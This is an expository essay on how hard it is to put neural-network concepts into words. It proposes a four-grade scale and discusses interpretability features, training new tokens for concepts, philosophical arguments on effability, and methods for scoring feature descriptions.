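# Degrees of Inexpressibility for Machine Concepts

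## What makes a machine concept hard to put into words

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses the intermediate steps. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those steps, have found that the steps often sort inputs into groups. Some of these groups match a human word, as with the units in vision networks that respond to curves, but others match no word that anyone has come up with.

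Machine concepts that have no human word differ in how hard they are for people to learn. People may already sort things the same way without having coined a term for it. They may need a sentence of explanation or months of practice, or they may be unable to learn the concept at all. These four cases form a scale of inexpressibility. No single author proposed this scale, which combines ideas from interpretability, linguistics and philosophy.

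### Concepts, activations and features

A concept, as used here, is a way of sorting cases that a person or a network can apply to new cases. Anyone who can pick out the animals with beaks from pictures of unfamiliar animals has the concept of a beak. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the source of the beak example, defines a concept more loosely as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help with a task. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) lists "equivalence classes, evaluations, skills". Evaluations fit the sorting definition well enough, since ranking essays amounts to sorting pairs of them, but skills fit it badly, since riding a bicycle doesn't sort anything. The sorting definition therefore leaves something out, but it lets two parties find out whether they share a concept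 by comparing how they sort the same cases.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations, often a direction in activation space, that researchers take to stand for a concept. The concept is their interpretation of the pattern. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the usual picture. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus whatever other features contribute. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can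 therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial networks and were cautious about how far it applies to large ones.

Researchers commonly extract features from a language model by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a few active entries in a very long list. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used lists of up to 131,000 entries for one layer of one model. That is more than the number of words most adults know, although the entries may not all stand for separate concepts.

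A feature can exist without a word for it because training preserves a distinction if it helps the network get its outputs right, while speakers coin a word when enough of them want to mention the same thing often enough. The distinctions that meet these two conditions overlap but need not be the same. Hewitt and colleagues point out that no language has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one person's table, because nobody would get to use it twice. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans understand, but decided against it because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might pick up on some chemical structure that no chemist yet recognises. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single unit, which doesn't require that humans understand it.

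A feature's effect can also be easy to describe even when the texts that activate it are not. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model write words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the texts that activate it.

### The diagram of human and machine concepts

In 2022 the interpretability researcher Been Kim gave an invited talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, comparing what humans can represent with what machines can. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she expected some overlap, but also much that only humans can represent and much that only machines can. Hewitt and colleagues reproduce her diagram, in which region H holds human concepts and region M holds machine concepts. The overlap is M∩H, the concepts only humans have are H−M, and those only machines have are M−H.

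Kim's example for M−H is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled the commentators and turned the game. A move is not itself a concept, and Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo may have had a general pattern behind it that people have yet to understand.

The diagram is a useful reminder that the overlap is not the whole of M, and Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has been done as though it were. It is less useful for explaining why a concept is hard to put into words, partly because it doesn't specify whose concepts H contains. In another talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim explains M−H through the Korean word *jeong*, a kind of affection that grows over time. To make an outsider understand it, she would have to tell them a lot about Korean culture.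 But whether *jeong* lies in H depends on whether the humans are Korean or have had it explained to them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that human concepts differ between cultures and languages. The diagram also doesn't show how far outside H a concept lies, so a concept that people could learn from an afternoon's reading appears in the same region as one that no human could ever learn.

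### Inexpressible to whom, and at what length

Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, treat ineffability, the difficulty of putting something into words, as a matter of degree. They call something weakly ineffable if it is hard to express only in a particular language at a particular time, or even only in one person's version of that language. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no words for numbers or colours, so its speakers cannot say "seven red tins" in it. Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue. A speaker can say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the listener has to guess how shallow the sea is and may think the remark is about texture.

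How well something can be put into words depends on the speaker and the hearer as well as the language. Two people with the same vocabulary and the same skill can differ in how well they explain that skill. Levinson and Majid give the example of a man blind from birth. English has the word "red", but no amount of description seems to convey to him what red looks like.

How hard a concept is to put into words also depends on how many words or how much time is available. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may be describable in existing words, though the description might be long and cumbersome. Their objection is to the words and time it would take. Someone who had to spell out the meaning of "house" at every mention would never get to concepts that build on it, such as "houseboat".

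Several philosophers have denied that anything is inexpressible in principle. John Searle held that people can say anything they can think, because any language can be enriched until it can express the thought. Levinson and Majid, following the philosopher André Kukla, think the arguments for such views fail. Even if Searle is right, enriching a language takes work, and his principle leaves open how much work a given concept needs.

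### A test of agreement

As a working definition, a message conveys a concept C to a hearer if, after receiving it, the hearer's classifications of unseen cases match C's at or above a chosen rate. The message can be a word, a paragraph or a year of lessons. The cases must be unseen because the hearer could otherwise memorise the answers.

Psychologists ran a similar test in the 1960s. Levinson and Majid describe experiments in which one person described a colour and another tried to pick it out of an array. Paulo and colleagues test descriptions of a language model's features in a comparable way. Another language model reads the description of a feature and then has to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

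Raw agreement is a poor measure here. By Paulo and colleagues' estimate, the texts that activate a typical feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones, so a hearer who answered "no" every time would be right more than 99.99% of the time and would have learned nothing. The remedy is to average over the two kinds of case:

balanced agreement = ½ × (share of C's cases that the hearer accepts + share of all other cases that the hearer rejects)

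The hearer who always says no now scores 0.5, the same as a coin.

A high score is not evidence that a description conveyed anything if a rule can reach that score without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored evaluations of 500 features from GPT-2 small, an early language model. In these evaluations, a scoring model reads a description, looks at short passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In 91.3% of the passages that activated the feature, the activation peaked on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and accepted any passage whose middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the scoring models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and under another assumption about their placement the rule's accuracy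 drops to 0.880. In the few items that could show whether the scoring models used this rule, they rarely did.

So the test needs two controls, one with no message and one with a message that belongs to another concept. On passages cut at random points to remove the clue of position, Chen found that one scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones, a difference attributable to the message.

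### The four grades

A concept's grade is the least demanding way to convey it that passes the test, for a given group of hearers with a given language and budget.

| Grade | Name | Cheapest thing that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnamed concept | A label, with a case or two to attach it to |
| 2 | Describable concept | A phrase or longer description in existing words |
| 3 | Teachable concept | A course of examples and practice |
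| 4 | Out-of-reach concept | Nothing, for any human |

Before the word "doomscroll" caught on, many people had stayed up late reading one piece of bad news after another, and could tell this from ordinary browsing. They already had the concept and lacked only a name for it.

Words whose letters run in alphabetical order, such as "almost" and "begin", form a describable concept. Few people have ever sorted words this way, but anyone who reads the description can do it at once with hardly any mistakes. Translators' glosses are often less reliable. Hewitt and colleagues render the Dutch *gezelligheid* as a sense of warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in company, but someone who reads that gloss might not pick out the same evenings as a Dutch speaker.

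A face is a good example of a teachable concept. Most people can pick out a cousin in photographs, but hardly anyone could describe her well enough for a stranger to do the same. The stranger can learn to recognize her by meeting her a few times.

Out-of-reach concepts have no such example. A feature that nobody understands can be identified as a candidate by its number in a list, but it is hard to show that every description and every course of training would fail, because past failures cover only the attempts people have made. Red is not an example, since sighted people have it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human minds have built-in limits on the hypotheses they can entertain, which is a reason to expect out-of-reach concepts but not an example of one. Donald Davidson doubted that it makes sense to speak of conceptual schemes that nobody could translate. Levinson and Majid's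 strong ineffability covers things that people can think but no language can code, so it does not include out-of-reach concepts.

### Recognising, defining and deferring

The scale can conflate three abilities that often occur separately: recognising cases of a concept, stating its definition, and using a word for it on someone else's authority.

The standard illustration is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. Hatcheries employ specialists who do it at a glance, and *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts claim in many cases to have no idea how they decide. It also describes experts at identifying aircraft who could not explain how they had acquired the skill or how to pass it on, so training centres had to work out their methods partly by trial and error. These experts can recognise cases without being able to state a definition. Conversely, a student may be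 able to recite the rule for telling two mushrooms apart and still pick the wrong one.

Using a word on authority requires neither ability. A man blind from birth can say correctly that ripe tomatoes are red, and a car owner can ask a mechanic to replace the differential without being able to find it under the car. Both rely on other people to identify what the word applies to.

The agreement test measures only recognition. Hewitt and colleagues apply a different standard to neologisms, the new words they train into a model's vocabulary. A word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model then follows. A person could meet that standard by relying entirely on the model for the word's meaning. A feature that responds reliably to one class of texts shows, at most, that the model recognises the class. For the model to state a definition,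 the feature would also have to be available to whatever process produces its words.

### Moving down the scale

A concept's grade of inexpressibility can change. Biederman had puzzled over pictures of chicks' genitals, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), he and Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and studied the same pictures with his help. They noticed that a tiny bump, the bead, tends to be convex in males and flat or concave in females. They described this difference on one sheet of instructions with a few sketches, which took about a minute to read.

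Novices judged 18 pictures, half of them of males. They averaged 60.5% correct before the instructions and 84% after, while a comparison group that saw the pictures twice without the instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals averaged 72% on the same pictures, which an earlier researcher had chosen to show rare and difficult types. After the instructions, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals did, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

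Whether the sheet turned a teachable concept into a describable one depends on the rate of agreement required. The sheet is good enough if the requirement is 80% correct on these pictures. But professionals exceed 98% on live birds, and the ones Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% and two to six years to reach their best. Nobody showed that a sheet of paper could replace all of that experience. The sheet also used sketches, so its success doesn't show that words alone would be enough. The choice of cases matters as much as the required rate, since the professionals' score rises from 72% to 84% when the pictures are weighted by how common each type is.

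New vocabulary can move a concept further down the grades. Once a phrase has taught enough people to sort examples the same way, a short label is enough for anyone who already has the concept, and they can use that label in describing the next one. A concept's place among the first three grades can therefore change over time. Placing a concept in the fourth grade, however, means claiming that no possible teaching could get people to learn it, so if people later do learn it, the placement was wrong from the start.

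## Concepts that lack only a name

Linguists call it a lexical gap when people have a concept but their language has no word for it. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, which German calls *übermorgen*. Japanese has separate words for an older brother, *ani*, and a younger one, *otōto*, where English has only "brother". English speakers make plans two days ahead and know which of their brothers is older, so they can use these words correctly as soon as someone shows them what the words apply to. English can also describe these concepts in phrases, but English speakers don't get the concepts from the phrases.

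Supplying a missing word doesn't always convey the concept. The Korean *jeong* has no English equivalent, and Hewitt and colleagues add that it can mix love with hate. An English speaker who heard the word with one example might apply it to any long-standing fondness. A list of "untranslatable" words can therefore include concepts that differ in how hard they are to express.

### What a word adds

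Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) write in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that people coin words like "doomscrolling" when demand for a useful concept rises. People who already had the habit could then refer to it with a word instead of a sentence, and they could combine that word with others, for example to resolve to doomscroll less. The word's spread also showed them that other people had noticed the same habit.

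Psychologists have used colour to test whether a word does more than this. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, while English speakers can call them all "blue". In *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares and asked which of the lower two matched the top one. Russian speakers answered faster when the two blues had different Russian names than when they shared one. English speakers could also tell the blues apart, but they showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they had to silently rehearse words or digits during the task, but remained when they had to do a spatial memory task instead. This suggests that the names were helping during the task itself and had not permanently changed what the speakers could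 see.

A word can also help people keep a concept in mind. *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without number words. The participants could match a line of objects one for one while the line was in view, but they made mistakes when they had to do it from memory. They could recognise an exact match without a word for the number, but they lacked a way to keep the number in memory.

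Both experiments favour the modest view that a word makes an existing distinction faster to use and easier to remember. But they tested shades of blue and short lines of objects, which people can see. A word may matter more for a concept like inflation, which nobody can point to.

### Words and tokens

A language model's vocabulary of tokens doesn't match the words of any human language. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The concept of a black hole has a name in English but no single token in the five models tested by Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*.

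A model can represent a concept that has no token. Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a multi-token word, the early layers rapidly lose information about the separate pieces. They take this as a sign that the model has combined the pieces into one item of an implicit vocabulary. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested the idea by inserting the activation from a word's last token into a fresh run of the model and checking whether the model wrote out the whole word. This failed at every layer for 22.6% of the multi-token words. The model may have no single item for those words, or the method may have missed it.

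Several tools for reading a model's activations translate them into ranked lists of tokens, which is a problem when a concept has no token of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces one such tool, the Jacobian lens, which finds, for a given token, the direction in activation space that on average makes a model more likely to output it. The lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears in its output as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that the two belong together.

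Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first infer that the object is a black hole. The lens ranked "black" eighth, but that word alone could just as well be the start of "black coffee". Their own method has the model extend such fragments into candidate phrases, then compares an activation derived from each phrase with the one under study.

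Gong and colleagues tested 2,400 sentences per model. The right phrase reached the top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of sentences, depending on the model and the lens. When they added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the range rose to 80.2% to 98.8%. Coming up with the name was harder than recognising it, so a feature that seems to have no name may have an ordinary two-word one that nobody has proposed.

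### Training a new token

Researchers can also give a concept a token of its own. The method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed changes nothing in the model except the embedding of the new token, which is the list of numbers that stands for that token at the model's input. It works as follows:

1. Add a new token w to the vocabulary, and give it an embedding E_w, copied from some existing word such as "ensure" or "accurate".
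2. Freeze every other number in the model.
3. Write prompts x that contain the token, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a w answer."
4. Pair each prompt with a chosen answer y_c that shows the concept and a rejected answer y_r that doesn't. The rejected answer is often what the model would have written anyway.
5. Adjust E_w in many small steps, so that the model comes to favour the chosen answers.

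In symbols, with D standing for the set of prompts and answer pairs, training looks for the embedding that minimises the average loss:

min over E_w of 𝔼_D [ L(x, y_c, y_r) ]

Several losses would do. The one in most of these experiments, called APO-up, is

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y_c|x) / p(y_r|x) ) − log( p₀(y_c|x) / p₀(y_r|x) ) ] ) − log σ( β log( p(y_c|x) / p₀(y_c|x) ) )

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer with the current embedding, and p₀ is the probability before training. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.2. The first term shrinks as the model's preference for the chosen answer rises above its starting level. The second shrinks as the chosen answer itself becomes more probable. Hewitt and colleagues added the second term because, without it, both answers became less probable during training and the model's text became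 incoherent.

The formula above follows Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Both papers led by Hewitt have a plus sign instead of the minus inside the first term. This looks like a mistake, because with a plus sign the term would no longer measure the change from the starting model.

Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it processes a prompt without the new token exactly as it did before. In Mistral 7B, the model Park and colleagues used, the training adjusts only 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for the light form of fine-tuning they compared it with. Hewitt and colleagues blocked their model from producing the token, so the new word worked only in prompts.

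*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a variant that trains the embedding on definitions of a concept, such as hallucination, instead of pairs of answers. The token then abbreviates a description that people have already written.

### What the new tokens could do

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. They asked it for answers of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000, and none of its answers to the test instructions were the right length. Its recipe for tiramisu fell 344 words short of the 600-word minimum. They then replaced the word "ensure" in these requests with a new token and trained the token on 700 instructions, using answers of the right length as the preferred ones. Many more of the model's answers then fell within the limits.

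Their other test concerned variety. When they asked Gemma to pick a whole number from 1 to 9, its answer was nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. They trained a "diversity" token on pairs of responses to an instruction, in which the chosen response was new and the rejected one repeated the previous response. With this token in the prompt, the model's guesses were more varied and included the target much sooner.

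Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues ran a more systematic test on a later model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, with seven concepts. For each one, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times in the required manner, which gave 2,100 training instances. They then tried the token on 100 other questions and computed how much of the distance from the model's ordinary behaviour to the training answers it had covered:

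share of gap closed = (score with token − ordinary score) / (training-data score − ordinary score)

| Concept | Measure | Ordinary answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% |
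| Flattery | Rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% |
| Refusal | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% |

The average is 92%, with long text far below the rest. The token may not be the cause, since a detailed English instruction to write at overwhelming length closed only 39% of the same gap. It may be hard to get the model to write 1,500 words however people ask. Training with a loss that only made the chosen answers more probable, with no rejected answers for contrast, averaged 70% and closed just 30% of the gap for "like".

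A real word also has to work in sentences its learner hasn't seen. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this with five of the seven concepts. Tokens trained on a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap when the test prompt used that pattern, 75% on average across a set of prompts that included rewordings, and 52% when the prompt asked for two of the concepts at once. Training on more patterns made the tokens less dependent on any one pattern, raising the last two figures to 96% and 76%.

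These experiments show that a new token can convey a concept to a model. They provide much less evidence about concepts without names, because English already had words for nearly all the concepts involved. For example, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues produced the training answers for short text by telling the stronger model to be as concise as possible, and they could have given Gemma the same instruction.

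Park and colleagues made that comparison on Mistral 7B. For answers of under 50 words, their token closed 95.5% of the gap and the English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the token closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a much wider difference on models that had not yet been fine-tuned. An English label for a reckless trait multiplied the odds of a reckless answer, relative to its matched alternative, by about 55 to 1.2 million. A trained token multiplied them by about 2 to 5 on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. On a third model, OLMo, any one-word system prompt, even "thing", had about the same effect as the label.

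One of the concepts that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested comes close to lacking only a name. They trained a token for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, finds more probable than a reference answer. No everyday word covers this, and the definition gives a person little idea of what to look for. With the token, 66.7% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples. This shows that Gemma could pick up the concept, but not whether people already sort answers this way, which decides whether the concept lacks only a name or belongs to a higher grade.

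### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that understanding AI requires new words. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. To understand or control a machine, people have to learn its concepts and teach it their own. When people face this problem with each other, they coin words. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing the position of the pieces every time would be impractical.

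Hewitt and colleagues also think new words would protect researchers from overestimating how much a model's concepts resemble their own. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate name, sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. This is sensible, but they offer no evidence that such labels change how researchers behave.

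One objection is that models have come to share more human concepts as they have grown, so further growth might close the gap between human and machine concepts without new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer for reasons no person can follow. They also expect the gap to widen once machines surpass people, since people don't yet know how to do what such machines do. That reply is stronger for a system like AlphaGo than for a chatbot that writes emails, and the objection could be right about some concepts and wrong about others. Another objection, that people can combine existing words and don't need new ones, concerns describable concepts.

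Hewitt and colleagues concede that, even if the argument succeeds, a label lets people refer to a concept without understanding it. In one of their experiments, for example, they had Gemma rate its own answers from 1 to 5 and trained a token, good_M, on pairs of its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely *not* good_M" one, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's own ratings averaged 3.8 for "extremely good_M" answers and 3.2 for "extremely *not* good_M" answers.

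Anyone can now invoke Gemma's notion of a good answer by typing one word. They can also learn from the results that, for instance, Gemma tends to rate refusals poorly. But they couldn't yet sort unfamiliar answers as Gemma would. Hewitt and colleagues therefore say that a successful new word should refer to something just beyond what its learners can already do, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A name alone is thus most useful when people already have the concept, but that is also when it teaches them least about the machine.

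### Evidence that only a name is missing

None of the experiments with trained tokens tested whether a person could learn the concept from the new word. The scores came from counting words and sentences or from other language models acting as judges. To show that a model's concept lacks only a name, researchers would have to test people.

Suppose a feature responds to messages in which someone says goodbye and then keeps talking. Most people know this kind of message, but English has no standard word for it. Researchers could show people two examples, call them "flonks", and ask which of a hundred new messages are also flonks. If people's choices match the feature's responses, allowing for how rare flonks are, they probably had the concept already. Two examples are too few to teach it, since they also fit many other concepts, such as messages to relatives or messages about travel.

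The number of examples therefore has to stay small. If agreement is poor after two messages and good after two hundred, people have learned the concept during the test, and it belongs with the teachable concepts. A comparison group should see the same two messages without the made-up word. If that group does equally well, the word doesn't help people recognise the concept, although it may still help them discuss and remember it.

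Researchers would also need to look for an existing name, including names several words long, since the results of Gong and colleagues suggest that a search can fail even when a name exists. The hundred messages also have to include near misses, such as long messages with the goodbye at the end. People who had merely matched the feature to a familiar concept, as one might match sentiment_M to sentiment, would do well on easy cases and make mistakes only where the feature and the concept differ.

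## Concepts that existing words can describe in combination

When speakers of Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, began to write in it, they called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, takes these examples from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who believed that any language could convey any thought in this way. The first phrase seems better than the second. Someone who had never seen a screw could probably pick one out of a box of nails after hearing "rotating nail", but someone who had never seen chalk might think "writing soap" was for washing.

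Philosophers and linguists argued about whether combinations of familiar words can express every thought long before anyone asked the same about neural networks.

### Whether whatever can be thought can be said

John Searle's principle of expressibility holds that people can enrich a language until it expresses any thought. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he wrote that whatever a speaker can mean, it is possible to say. Fraissler states the principle more broadly in *Thought Language Reasoning*, saying that whatever can be thought can also be said. Navarro-Reyes (2009) explains in *Can We Say What We Mean?* that speakers may lack the right words because they haven't learned them or because the language doesn't have them, and that Searle thought people could always learn or add the missing words.

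Enos quotes Jerrold Katz's principle of effability as "Each proposition can be expressed by some sentence in any natural language". A proposition is something true or false, such as the claim that snow is white. What red looks like to a sighted person is not obviously a proposition, so a blind man's failure to learn it from a description would not refute Katz. The principle also allows the sentence to be far too long for anyone to say.

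Katz offered little evidence for this. He observed that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they think, and that when they don't, they blame themselves rather than the language. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has struggled to express a thought, and asked how Katz could know that the speaker was at fault.

*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* defends effability on the ground that a single counterexample would refute it and nobody has produced one. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, because it is hard to see what one would look like. Anyone who proposes one has to indicate which thought they mean, and Navarro-Reyes points out that this seems to require expressing it. Comparing languages helps only a little. Enos notes that when a bilingual speaker says a sentence has no equivalent in her other language, she may have overlooked a long and unnatural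 one.

One mathematical objection to Katz's principle is that there are more facts than sentences. The possible sentences of a language can be put in a numbered list, but the real numbers cannot, and there is at least one fact about each real number. Katz answered that his principle requires a sentence for every proposition, not for every fact. Enos finds this odd because it seems to imply that some facts about numbers are unthinkable even in principle. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because a network on a finite computer has only finitely many possible activations.

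Searle's own later work raises a more relevant objection. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but running a lawnmower over a cake would not satisfy a request to cut it. The hearer has to know how people normally cut cakes. In *The limits of expressibility*, Recanati (2002) argues that no sentence can spell out all of this background, because the added words need background of their own. Navarro-Reyes accepts that a speaker can state any one of these background assumptions, but not all of them together. Descriptions of machine concepts have the same weakness. A person who reads that a feature responds to "mentions of cutting" has to guess whether that includes haircuts and budget cuts, and the feature may not respond to the same cases a person would include.

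A describable concept also needs a description that someone can learn from, and a sentence can state a fact without providing one. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, observes that if Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence that states it. He notes that this may not work for every fact, since there might be one that people can think about only together with others, so that nobody could single it out. But even when the stipulation works, a hearer who doesn't know what Alice is thinking learns nothing from "Xyzzies".

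Searle's principle is also limited to what speakers can mean. If a person can grasp a network's concept, the principle implies that words for it are possible, but it gives no reason to think that a person can grasp the concept. According to Enos, Katz meant his broader principle to cover every thought that is possible in principle, and he held that creatures with more advanced minds could use English to express propositions that humans cannot grasp. But a sentence that no human could understand would not convey a network's concept to people.

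### The claim that we already have all the words

Hewitt and colleagues consider a version of this claim for machines as an objection to their proposal to coin new words. On this view, people often extend their knowledge by combining what they already know into a longer description, so researchers only need methods for turning machine concepts into ordinary language. Its supporters add, "We can't understand what we can't describe."

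Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept but expect some descriptions to be too cumbersome to use. The remaining disagreement between the two sides is about how hard these descriptions are to use, and a coined word could abbreviate a description once somebody has found it.

People can also avoid repeating a long description without coining a word. Katz thought that context saves speakers from spelling everything out. Recanati quotes his example of a speaker who says "Thank God, he's gone" instead of identifying the man by the stupid question he has just asked about the mental and the physical. This works when two people have just heard the same question. It would work less well for someone reading about the ten-thousandth feature in a list, who shares no such context with the network.

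### How much twenty words can distinguish

A simple calculation gives a lower limit on length. Suppose the speaker and the hearer share a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question with equally likely answers. A string of 20 words therefore conveys at most

20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits.

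This is generous, because it counts every string of 20 words, including nonsense.

Sorting 1,000 cases into "yes" or "no" by coin toss has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results, so specifying one takes 1,000 bits. At 15.6 bits per word, a description would need at least 65 words. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words and about 10³⁰¹ sortings, so at most one sorting in 10²⁰⁷ could have its own 20-word description. Nearly all sortings have no short description in English or any other language with a vocabulary of that size.

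The minimum is lower if the hearer may make some mistakes, because one description can then serve for many similar sortings. It falls from 65 words to 35 if 10% of the answers may be wrong, and to 20 or fewer if 20% may be wrong. Rare concepts also have a lower minimum. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 cases out of 1,000, so specifying one of them takes 78 bits, or five words. But to get near these minimums, the speaker and the hearer would need a codebook that assigned a sorting to every string of words. English is not such a codebook, so real descriptions of arbitrary sortings would usually be much longer.

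Concepts that a network learns are not arbitrary in the way that a series of coin tosses is. Describing another thousand tosses would take another 1,000 bits, while the description "words whose letters run in alphabetical order" sorts every word in the dictionary without getting any longer. To work on new inputs, a network has to rely on patterns that continue beyond its training examples. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, say that the training data limit which concepts a model can learn, and that a model probably can't represent a concept that is absent from them. A language model's training data are mostly text that people wrote, which gives some reason to expect its concepts to be describable.

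Even a concept that is simple for the network can take a long description in English. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, for example, a direction stored at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits. Writing it out at 15.6 bits per word would take about 4,200 words, which would mean nothing to a reader without the network. There may be a far shorter description in terms of what the texts have in common, but the calculation doesn't show whether one exists, so researchers have to look for it.

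### How language models describe features

An autoencoder often has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but studies that inspect them by hand typically cover about a hundred, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore use language models to write and check descriptions of the features.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a convenient example because it limits each description to 20 words. The procedure groups documents by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate group for documents that don't activate it. It then cuts a snippet from each sampled document around the token with the highest activation, and marks every token whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes the description from these snippets. The same model then receives only the description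 and a set of documents, and predicts which group each document came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true groups. The experiments used 10 documents to write each description and 50 to test it.

Other methods only ask whether a text activates the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score for M texts as

score = (1/M) × (number of texts for which the prediction is right).

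This is raw agreement, so it is informative only if the chosen texts include enough that activate the feature.

A single test can also favour a description that is too broad or too narrow. If a feature responds to bread recipes, "food" covers all the texts that activate it, while "recipes for rye bread" misses most of them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that tests on known activating texts penalise the narrow description. It adds that tests in which a model writes new texts from the description penalise the broad one, because most texts about food won't activate the feature. The paper also uses a third kind of test, which turns the feature up or off while the model is writing and checks whether the text changes as the description predicts.

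### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The method became popular in 2023, when Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons (individual units) in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the descriptions, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many of those neurons may not have represented a single concept. Researchers have since moved to describing features that autoencoders extract.

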